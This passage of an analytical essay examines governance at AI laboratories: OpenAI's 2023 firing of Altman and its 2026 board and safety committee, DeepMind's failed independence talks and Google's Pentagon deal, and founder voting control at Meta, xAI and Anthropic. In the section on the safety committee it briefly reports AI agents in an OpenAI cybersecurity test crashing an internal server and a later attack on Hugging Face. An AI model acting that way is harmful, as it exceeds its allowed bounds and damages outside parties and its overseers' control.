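The directors could have held out even if it ruined the company. The staff wrote that the board had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The remark shocked people, but it makes sense for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, because closing the company might be the best thing its directors can do if it becomes dangerous. Microsoft's offer undermined this reasoning, because the same people would have continued the same work at a company with a duty to its shareholders and no nonprofit above it. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission (California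 Insider).

Suppose, for illustration, that the directors valued a fully staffed OpenAI at 100 under a chief executive they trusted and at 60 under Altman. If the value fell in proportion to the number of people who left, keeping Altman out made sense as long as at least 60% of the staff, or 462 people, stayed. Only 23 had not signed the letter, so 439 of the 747 signatories, or 59%, would have had to be bluffing. Now suppose that people who left would do some harm to the mission by working at Microsoft, so that losing the entire staff was worth −20 instead of 0. The board would then have needed two-thirds of the staff to stay, and about 66% of the signatories to be bluffing. Perhaps that many were, but the directors had very little time to decide and could not have undone a mistake.

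### Money, a botched firing or a loss of trust

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them or its finances. The view that a safety structure failed because too much money was at stake therefore fits how the episode ended better than how it began.

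Safety and trust are hard to separate, however. In his report, which the board partly relied on, Sutskever had accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Part-time directors also learn about most safety problems from the executives, so they cannot judge whether a model is safe if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

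Another explanation is that the board had a case but handled it badly. WilmerHale found that the directors acted in a hurry, without making a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Nadella called the affair "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers from board members about their reasons. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

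The directors had some excuse for their secrecy before they fired Altman on Friday. If they believed he was misleading them, warning him would have given him time to organise against them. But this does not explain their silence afterwards. By Monday he had organised anyway, and the staff had to choose between a leader they knew and directors who would not explain themselves. A few documented examples of Altman misleading the board might have divided the employees, though most might still have signed the letter calling on the board to resign.

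WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. Some of its findings supported the old board. It concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for removing Altman, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor as saying the review found that the old board had "acted in good faith". But the committee overseeing the review consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary.

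The best-known finding in that summary is that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding is narrow, because very little conduct obliges a board to fire someone, and the old directors had needed only a reasonable judgment that he should go. The new directors used the same discretion to keep him, and in March 2024 they gave him back his board seat. Toner and McCauley replied that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, Techlife News, 2024).

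These explanations are compatible. Distrust seems to have caused the dismissal, and the board's haste and silence deprived it of support it might have won. The money at stake and Microsoft's offer then made it very hard for the board to persist. It is uncertain whether a properly prepared board would have prevailed against the same financial pressure.

### Altman's candour under oath

The people involved testified under oath in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether Altman was honest.

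Sutskever confirmed that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had described Altman as pitting executives against one another, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). He said he had changed sides because he feared the firing would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". He did not say he had found his accusations false. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She and McCauley both said he had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied, according to The Next Web. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Murati as a fourth witness who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived colleagues.

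Altman disagreed with all of them. Asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he paused and said, "I think so." He later said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo said that people who had done business with Altman had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He would not accept that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Molo also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, because Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest through another investment.

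Toner and McCauley's evidence should be treated with caution because they had lost their seats in the dispute and a hostile lawyer was using it to help a competitor. It is harder to attribute Murati's and Sutskever's testimony to resentment, because both had supported Altman's return in 2023. But the four witnesses were not all independent sources, because the other directors had drawn on Sutskever's report. Taken together, the testimony makes it likely that the board sincerely believed the reason it gave, and several people who knew Altman well evidently shared its concern, but this was not enough to make the dismissal stand.

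### Two boards with nearly the same members

The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's directors comes from its special shares, not its 26% stake, so other investors cannot outvote it. But this works only if the Foundation's directors are willing to overrule the company's, and most of them are the same people. In May 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. OpenAI added two more people to both boards in July. Not For Private Gain pointed out that each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". At the trial, Molo asked Altman whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while, then said he had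 "no present intent of doing so".

To address the overlap between the two boards, OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires directors who serve on both to take annual training on their separate duties, taught by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. It also required that, within a year, at least two directors serve on the Foundation's board alone. The Delaware Department of Justice set the same condition.

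Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the first of the two. He chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and may attend all meetings of the company's board, but cannot vote. The second, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and then founded a nonprofit research centre. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also sits on the committee and observes the company's board. *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026) reports that Christiano has said the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that OpenAI's leaders were probably not looking for a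 compliant overseer.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee predates the restructuring. According to The Decoder, OpenAI made it an independent oversight body in September 2024, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman as members. Altman had been a member but stepped down that year.

Under the California agreement, the company must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk limits. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor interviewed for Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), thought this implied a "pretty active role". Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed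 powers the committee already had. They did add a requirement that the Foundation tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, so a future board could not weaken it quietly.

Altman or someone he designates still makes the first decision on a release, so the committee's role is to decide whether to intervene. It relies heavily on what the company's managers tell it about their tests.

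Kolter testified that, besides the two delays the committee formally requested, its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is evidence that the committee does more than approve what it receives. But the committee has not shown that it can overrule Altman, because as far as outsiders know, he has never resisted it. The company may respect the committee, or the committee may not yet have asked for anything that would hurt the company. OpenAI has released too few details for outsiders to tell which.

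Events that summer raised doubts about how much the committee knows. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all work part-time, had its own staff. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization", even though the Foundation has the power to halt the company's models.

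### Whether the new structure would have saved the dismissal

If today's directors tried to dismiss Altman over his candour, they would face much the same difficulties as in 2023, and in some respects worse ones. The 2026 figures in the table are based on the assumption that nobody has left either board since May and that a simple majority is enough.

| | November 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
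| Votes needed to dismiss Altman | 4 of 6 | 5 of 9 on the company's board |
| Votes needed to replace directors who refuse | Same board | 6 of 11 on the Foundation's board |
| Valuation of the company | $86 billion | $852 billion |
| State agreements on the nonprofit's control | None | California and Delaware |

At the higher valuation, employees and investors stand to lose far more in a crisis. Microsoft has less influence over OpenAI now that its licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. But any wealthy competitor could repeat Microsoft's offer to the staff, and the state agreements do not prevent this. The advance notice that OpenAI must give California's attorney general does not cover a change of chief executive, and no official can order employees to stay.

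The directors have also changed. In the days around his return, Altman discussed candidates for the new board with Microsoft's executives. Nadella testified that he had objected to two people because of their ties to competitors, and one person he suggested later became a director, according to GeekWire. Nadella added, correctly, that the board could have ignored him, but a board that Altman and OpenAI's largest investor helped select seems less likely to fire Altman.

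The new structure would help more in a dispute about a particular model. In 2023 the directors' disagreement with Altman turned into a choice between keeping him and possibly losing the company. The committee can now delay a release without removing anyone. Under the invented figures used earlier, the directors would accept losing a third of the staff before backing down, and it is hard to imagine that many people resigning over a three-month delay. If shareholders complained, the directors could answer that they are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

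But the dispute in 2023 was about whether the directors could believe what Altman told them, and a power to halt releases does not solve that problem. If managers withheld a worrying test result, the committee would not know there was anything to halt. If the committee found out and no longer trusted the managers, the directors would again have to decide whether to dismiss the chief executive, with ten times as much money at stake.

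## What Google's promises to DeepMind's founders were worth

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. DeepMind's founders had the opposite problem after they sold their company to Google in 2014. They had some influence because Google needed them and their researchers, but Google owned the laboratory and could break any promise it had made them about safety or weapons.

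A founder can try to hold an owner to such a promise by suing, if it is in a contract, or by threatening to leave. Both are awkward for someone who now works for the owner and hopes to influence it from inside. The public has even less power, because the founder and the owner can normally agree to change the contract, and nobody else can enforce a term that protects the public if the founder stops insisting on it.

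### The terms of the 2014 sale

Google paid around $650 million for DeepMind, according to Euronext. The founders reportedly sold on the conditions that Google would set up an ethics and safety board and that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance. The sale agreement is not public, and the evidence is better for the board than for the exact terms on weapons.

The board first became public through a leak, and senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed, The Guardian reported in January 2017. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told the newspaper that Google's offer was not the highest to the best of his knowledge, though he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations. He said DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised a "neutral ethics and safety board". If he was right, the founders accepted less money partly in return for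 this promise, so they presumably expected it to have some effect.

The evidence for the weapons condition is mainly Hassabis's word. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes him as saying that under the agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". That is much broader than a ban on weapons and surveillance, since even software that schedules an army's truck repairs has a military purpose. Hassabis took part in the sale and had little reason to invent a term that would later embarrass him, so a term like this probably existed. Outsiders do not know how long it was meant to last or what DeepMind could do if Google ignored it.

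### Six years of negotiating for independence

The founders spent the next several years trying to replace Google's promises with a structure that Google could not change alone. The fullest account is Mallaby's, in an excerpt from *The Infinity Machine* first published in Colossus in March 2026. He had long conversations with Hassabis, so the account is probably closer to Hassabis's view than to Google's.

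| Date | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | The safety board meets at SpaceX | It never meets again |
| After the meeting | Plan for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents | Never takes effect |
| 2016 | Term sheet, an outline of a deal that lawyers would still have to turn into a contract | No final agreement |
| During the talks | Plan to walk away with $5 billion in backing; Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledges $1 billion | The founders stay |
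| June 2017 | The founders tell staff that DeepMind will become a "global interest company" | The draft comes back marked up ten days later |
| 2018 | Another term sheet, with $15 billion over ten years | No final agreement |
| 2021 | Google ends the talks | DeepMind remains Google's |

The safety board met at Musk's company, and four months later he helped found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind. Google could hardly discuss its most sensitive research in front of a competitor. That would explain why it dropped this board, but it could have appointed other people.

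In January 2016 a reporter asked Hassabis whether he would publish any information about the board. According to the Guardian, he answered, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," and added that so far its purpose was mostly to educate its members. The board had met once, but his answer implied a working body, and by Mallaby's account there was no second meeting. A year later, DeepMind still refused to tell the newspaper who was on the board or whether it had officially met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended DeepMind's silence, saying it was probably more important to do the job well than quickly. That was a reasonable view in 2017, when outsiders could not tell whether the board was working slowly or had been abandoned.

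The nine-member board would have changed much more. Alphabet and DeepMind would each have held three seats, so either side would have needed two of the three independent members to outvote the other. Alphabet would have gone from deciding everything to having to persuade outsiders, while still funding DeepMind. DeepMind understandably wanted this, but it is hard to see why an owner would agree to it unless it would otherwise lose the researchers altogether.

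The walk-away plan could have provided that threat. The plan was serious, but the sums involved were small compared with what the founders wanted from Google. The 2018 term sheet averaged $1.5 billion a year. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted eight months, and the full $5 billion three years and four months. Google would also have kept the software and the computers. Altman's threat to leave OpenAI in 2023 was stronger because Microsoft backed him.

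The founders seem to have misjudged their position over the "global interest company," a name that implied it would serve the world's interests as well as its owner's. They announced it to their staff while its terms were still open, and ten days later they had a marked-up draft to negotiate over. Alphabet held a veto throughout and did not need to use it openly. A term sheet has no force until somebody signs a contract, so an owner content with the existing arrangement can preserve it by continuing to negotiate.

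According to a May 2021 article in The Verge Today, based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, Google ended years of negotiation by rejecting DeepMind's plea for more independence, while it was covering the laboratory's large losses and wanted to make money from its research. Google's position was understandable, because its managers answer to shareholders, who had paid for DeepMind and would have been giving up control of it for nothing.

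Hassabis then stopped seeking a structure and tried to build trust with Google's leaders instead. According to Turner, he told his biographer that he wanted to be "at the table" to help make decisions when a safety issue came up. Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), points out that Hassabis adopted this approach only after Pichai had refused him a structure. That timing doesn't make the approach wrong, but it does mean that Hassabis had no power to fall back on if Google's leaders broke that trust.

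### The weapons promise, 2018 to 2025

In 2018 Google publicly promised not to pursue certain uses of AI, including weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. The promise followed employee protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 employees had signed a petition against it and at least 13 had resigned, according to TechSpot. Google decided not to renew the contract, and included the promise in a set of AI principles it published in June. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research", Fortune (2018) reported.

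That October, Google withdrew its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion. The principles seem to have been one reason. If so, they led Google to give up something valuable, which OpenAI's mission statement mostly failed to do at OpenAI. Google lost only a chance of winning, since other companies were bidding too, but companies do not usually give up such chances because of principles they have published.

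The same year, DeepMind signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Its three founders also signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer who later became the company's chief scientist. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The pledge did not provide for penalties or inspections, but a change in Google's policy could not release the individual signers from their promise.

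Google kept its own exclusions until 4 February 2025, when Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive, announced new principles without them. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, according to Fortune (2025).

Hassabis defended the change in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying "Our values and our intent has not changed." He argued that circumstances had changed because many companies, including Chinese ones, now offered capable models, so Google's abstention would achieve less than before. He also thought Western democratic values were under threat and that Google had a duty to help where it could, for example in defending against cyber and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. He said Google would proceed only if the benefits substantially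 outweighed the risks, and he was comfortable that it had the right committees and "the right people actually in senior positions" to judge that.

In another interview, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that Hassabis cannot say this after announcing the removal of two prohibitions. The claim is partly defensible, because the 2018 document contained both the list of things Google would never do and the test of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, and the test survived. Hassabis may well have been telling the truth if he meant that his own values had not changed.

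But the list mattered because it meant nobody had to rely on those values. In 2019, a manager who wanted to build a targeting system had to explain why it wasn't a weapon, whereas after February 2025 the manager only had to persuade senior colleagues that it would do more good than harm. Hassabis makes the familiar argument that restraint achieves little if a rival will supply the technology anyway. That may be correct, but it would also justify dropping almost any promise in a competitive industry.

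### The Pentagon contract

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, but Google accepted. Google already had a $200 million contract for the Pentagon to use its Gemini models on unclassified systems, and an amendment in late April extended this to classified work, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026).

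The contract is not public. The only public account of its wording comes from a report in The Information, which Reuters could not verify. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of that report, both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

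If the report is accurate, Google has very little to enforce. "Should not" is weaker than "must not", and Turner regards the clause as non-binding. The reported wording does not define "appropriate". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) quotes Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, calling the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

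Google also cannot see how the Pentagon uses its AI for classified work. In a letter published the day before news of the deal broke, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse such work, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). They argued that Google could not monitor how anyone used its AI on networks with no outside connection, which left "trust us" as the only safeguard, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Like DeepMind's founders in their dealings with Google, Google now had a statement of good intentions from a party that kept the power to act otherwise.

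*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract in a message to staff the next day. The strongest evidence on Google's side is that in February it had left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The principles no longer prohibited such work, so judgment alone seems to have restrained Google, as Hassabis had said it would.

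Turner accepts that this review was effective, but objects that such a review works only when Google knows what a project is for. The purpose of a contest to build drone swarms is clear from its title, but under a contract for any lawful use, the military does not have to tell Google that it is about to use Gemini to choose targets, so Google may never have occasion to review that use.

The 2014 term, as Hassabis described it, plainly no longer holds, because the Pentagon is using DeepMind's models for military work. It had stopped holding even before the classified deal. Whether that contract broke the 2018 pledge is harder to judge. A signatory could say that Google sells a general-purpose tool and that the contract disavows autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner answers that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility" when the customer openly wants such weapons. He has the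 stronger argument about the word "support", but nobody outside the government knows whether Gemini has helped to build or operate such a weapon.

### Turner's attempt to stop it

Alex Turner was a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team. In January 2026 he began campaigning to make Google stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies, and the campaign shifted its focus to the Pentagon the following month. He wrote his two essays as a disappointed participant, but they are unusually specific, and he criticises his own decisions in them.

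He decided that a mass petition to Pichai would fail and that Google would fear losing a few irreplaceable people much more than losing a hundred ordinary engineers. So he concentrated on Dean, who co-led Gemini. About 250 employees signed a private petition asking Dean to fight for them. In March, Dean signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, while Google stayed silent.

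The brief had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because it had dropped Maven in 2018 and partly because its researchers had signed the brief. They worried that Google might back out again. Because Google had once acted on a principle, its commitment was credible to a customer, and this put it at a commercial disadvantage. It also gave Google a reason to make its next agreement more reassuring.

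Turner spent his holidays writing a 25-page counteroffer. It contained contract language on weapons and surveillance and a plan for a review body of seven people, two of them from Google's cloud business. The body would only advise, and could delay a contract for at most ten days. But if Google's leaders overrode it, a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose it, and to dissolve the body they would have to give notice and reveal any unresolved findings. Turner had noticed how quietly Google removed its 2018 exclusions, and wanted the next reversal to be public.

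Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that Dean head the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April, Turner sent the plan directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner writes that they passed him to junior colleagues, who liked the plan but expected an answer to take months. The senior staff then stopped replying. Google signed the contract less than four weeks after Turner wrote to Hassabis. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 pm. He left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android, also resigned over the contract and wrote that "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", according to TechRadar.

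The whole plan depended on a reasonable chief scientist choosing the first reviewers, and Dean left Google in August. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks Google could then have walked away, and that two large companies refusing together might have emboldened others. That is possible, but Google would have risked the punishment Anthropic received, and it does far more business with the government than Anthropic does.

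### What the seat at the table changed

Turner argues that if Hassabis's seat had real value, he would have "more to show for it". The strength of this argument depends on how likely Hassabis was to win limits on the contract even with real influence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the seat gives him real influence and that it gives him none. If real influence would produce a visible, binding limit in 90% of such contracts, and no influence would in 5%, then seeing no limit should lower the observer's estimate that he has real influence from 50% to about 10%. If the Pentagon was so determined that even real influence would have produced a limit only 40% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 39%. The truth seems closer to the second case, since the Pentagon was threatening a company that refused, so the contract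 by itself does not prove that the seat was worthless.

Google refused Hassabis the independence he wanted for years, but there is no good evidence that it overruled him on weapons. He announced the removal of the exclusions himself, and according to TechSpot he told staff that he was comfortable with Google's position and that it made sense to support elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity. He may have argued for tighter terms in private and lost. But it is at least as likely that he changed his mind about military work, or came to accept it as a compromise, and never used his influence against the contract.

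This second possibility is worse for anyone who relied on the 2014 promise. When an owner overrules a founder, other people might at least notice the disagreement. When the founder comes to share the owner's view, the promise disappears without a dispute, and the people it protected have no say. Hassabis may have been right to change his mind, given how much the world had changed since 2014. Turner also quotes him doubting that a governance board would act well "when it came to the crunch", and OpenAI's experience in 2023 gives him some support. But a board that met and published its reasons would have let outsiders judge whether the change was justified.

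Hassabis may have done some good that outsiders cannot see. He may have kept worse terms out of the contract or prompted the withdrawal from the drone contest. He may have delayed dangerous models, or won money for safety research that a more commercial manager would have spent on products. The public record would look the same whether he had a lot of this kind of influence or none.

### August 2026

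On 5 August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair. Google did not appoint another chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu took over with the title of senior vice president. In their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as one they had both wanted. Hassabis wrote that he had decided to hand over his operational duties to concentrate on "the big picture", and that he would keep advising both Pichai and DeepMind's new leaders. Pichai wrote that the company had to "accelerate all this work".

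Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that losing the chief executive's post meant losing some of the laboratory's separation from Google. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research. Google also had ordinary business reasons to reorganise, since its flagship model was months late. Even so, the person who now runs DeepMind day to day has the same kind of title as many other Google executives, and the founder who negotiated the 2014 terms can only advise him.

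Dean's departure became public the same day. He left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. He said that a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that aren't purely in its financial interests (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Turner added a note to his essay crediting Dean with honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Alphabet is a founding investor in the new company and will supply its computing power. Dean therefore gained a separate legal entity with Alphabet's money behind it by resigning, after DeepMind's founders had failed to get one in six years of negotiation from inside.

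Later that month, Google prepared to move DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* attributes the news to the Wall Street Journal, which had seen an internal email, and says the team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Some members feared they would lose access to the people who build Gemini and might then not know what to test for. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down.

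Both reports appeared before the move was due. Google did not deny the plan, but said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to make its models safe. Many other teams at Google do work on safety. But the testers would belong to the division whose president had defended the Pentagon contract in April. They would report to the people responsible for Google's relations with governments, even if they found a danger in a model that Google was eager to release.

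## Founders who hold the votes: Meta, xAI and Anthropic

DeepMind's founders had to ask Google for independence because they gave up their votes when they sold it the company. Zuckerberg, Musk and the founders of Anthropic kept a majority of the votes at the companies they run, so no other owner can order them to break a promise. The founders could still break it themselves, so anyone relying on the promise needs to know who could stop them.

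### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

In an ordinary company each share carries one vote, so a founder who sells 90% of the shares also gives up 90% of the votes. A company with unequal voting shares sells one-vote shares to the public, while the founder keeps shares with more votes, often ten each. If the founder owns 100 of a company's 1,000 shares, with ten votes each, the founder casts 1,000 votes and everyone else casts 900. With about 53% of the total, the founder can choose the whole board.

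A founder who owns a fraction *f* of such a company outvotes the other shareholders if 10*f* > 1 − *f*, which means *f* must be more than one-eleventh, or about 9.1%. The founder in the example is only just above this threshold. If the company raises money by selling 100 new one-vote shares, the two sides tie at 1,000 votes each. Founders who keep selling shares therefore tend to lose control eventually, unless the company finds a way to preserve their majority of the votes.

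Investors have largely accepted these terms. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control evidently doesn't ruin shareholders as a rule, but the founders of the most promising companies are also the ones best able to insist on it, and share prices don't show how founders treat people who own no shares.

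### Meta and the promise of open models

Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes with less than 14% of its shares, according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them. In 2019, a proposal for an independent chairman won about two-thirds of the votes cast by outside shareholders but failed because he opposed it.

Meta's shareholders also could not outvote Mark Zuckerberg on child safety. For years, the company resisted investors who raised the subject at annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of a Reuters report. Those investors may have been trying to save Meta money as well as protect children.

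Zuckerberg's position on releasing AI models is a simpler test, because he stated a principle publicly and later moved away from it. In July 2024 he published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, committing Meta to openly releasing its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without asking its developer. Zuckerberg argued that open release would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and he thought it suited Meta, whose business did not depend on selling access to models. The commitment was never absolute. That April, he had told an interviewer that Meta might hold back a model if its abilities became qualitatively different and releasing it seemed irresponsible.

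A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from the laboratory he had created to pursue superintelligence, and did not release its weights. The company said it hoped to open later versions.

Nobody can recall a powerful model's weights once a terrorist has a copy, which is a good reason to withhold them. Meta was also spending far more on AI than in 2024 and had more reason to charge for the results. Zuckerberg may have been motivated by safety, revenue or both.

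Nobody's objection could have had any effect. Developers who had built products on Llama, Meta's earlier family of models, could keep the copies they had, but they had no claim on the next model. The other shareholders lacked the votes to overrule Zuckerberg, and he could remove the directors. The same people would be just as powerless if he decided to publish the weights of a model that his own staff considered dangerous.

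### xAI and the purpose it dropped

When Musk announced xAI in July 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He had suggested on television that spring that an AI that cared above all about truth would probably not wipe out humanity, because it would find people an interesting part of the universe. He also complained that OpenAI had become closed and driven by profit. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes xAI as a company founded to rival both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a wish to compete is compatible with everything Musk said.

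xAI's legal form at first matched its stated ideals. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by 9 May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025, and had not announced the change. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three months before that May date for abandoning its founding purpose in favour of profit.

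The public probably lost little, since outsiders cannot enforce the status and the directors of a company that Musk controlled were unlikely to defy him over it. But for the same reasons, keeping it would have constrained him very little. He may have had an administrative reason for dropping it, such as making later mergers simpler. Even so, Musk was suing a competitor for abandoning its mission, and one might have expected him to explain why his own company was giving up its legal commitment to one.

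xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose main business is rockets and satellites. Musk ran both the buyer and the seller, and SpaceX's listing left power concentrated with him, as Ya Libnan notes. With his xAI co-founders reportedly all gone, nobody else who had helped set the original purpose remained to argue about it. If Musk decided that truth-seeking was less important than winning military contracts, the other shareholders could sell their stock but could not remove him.

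### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to go public, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. But Anthropic already had the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the directors, so the founders' new power had to coexist with it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes the resulting structure and calls it "novel".

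| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
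| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

In the general vote, shareholders elect the other three directors and decide almost all other shareholder matters. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of those three seats. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one director of their own, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong.

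Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Together, the founders therefore own about a tenth of the company, like the founder in the example above. But that founder could lose control when the company sold new shares, whereas the Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes however many shares Anthropic sells.

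### When the founders' control ends

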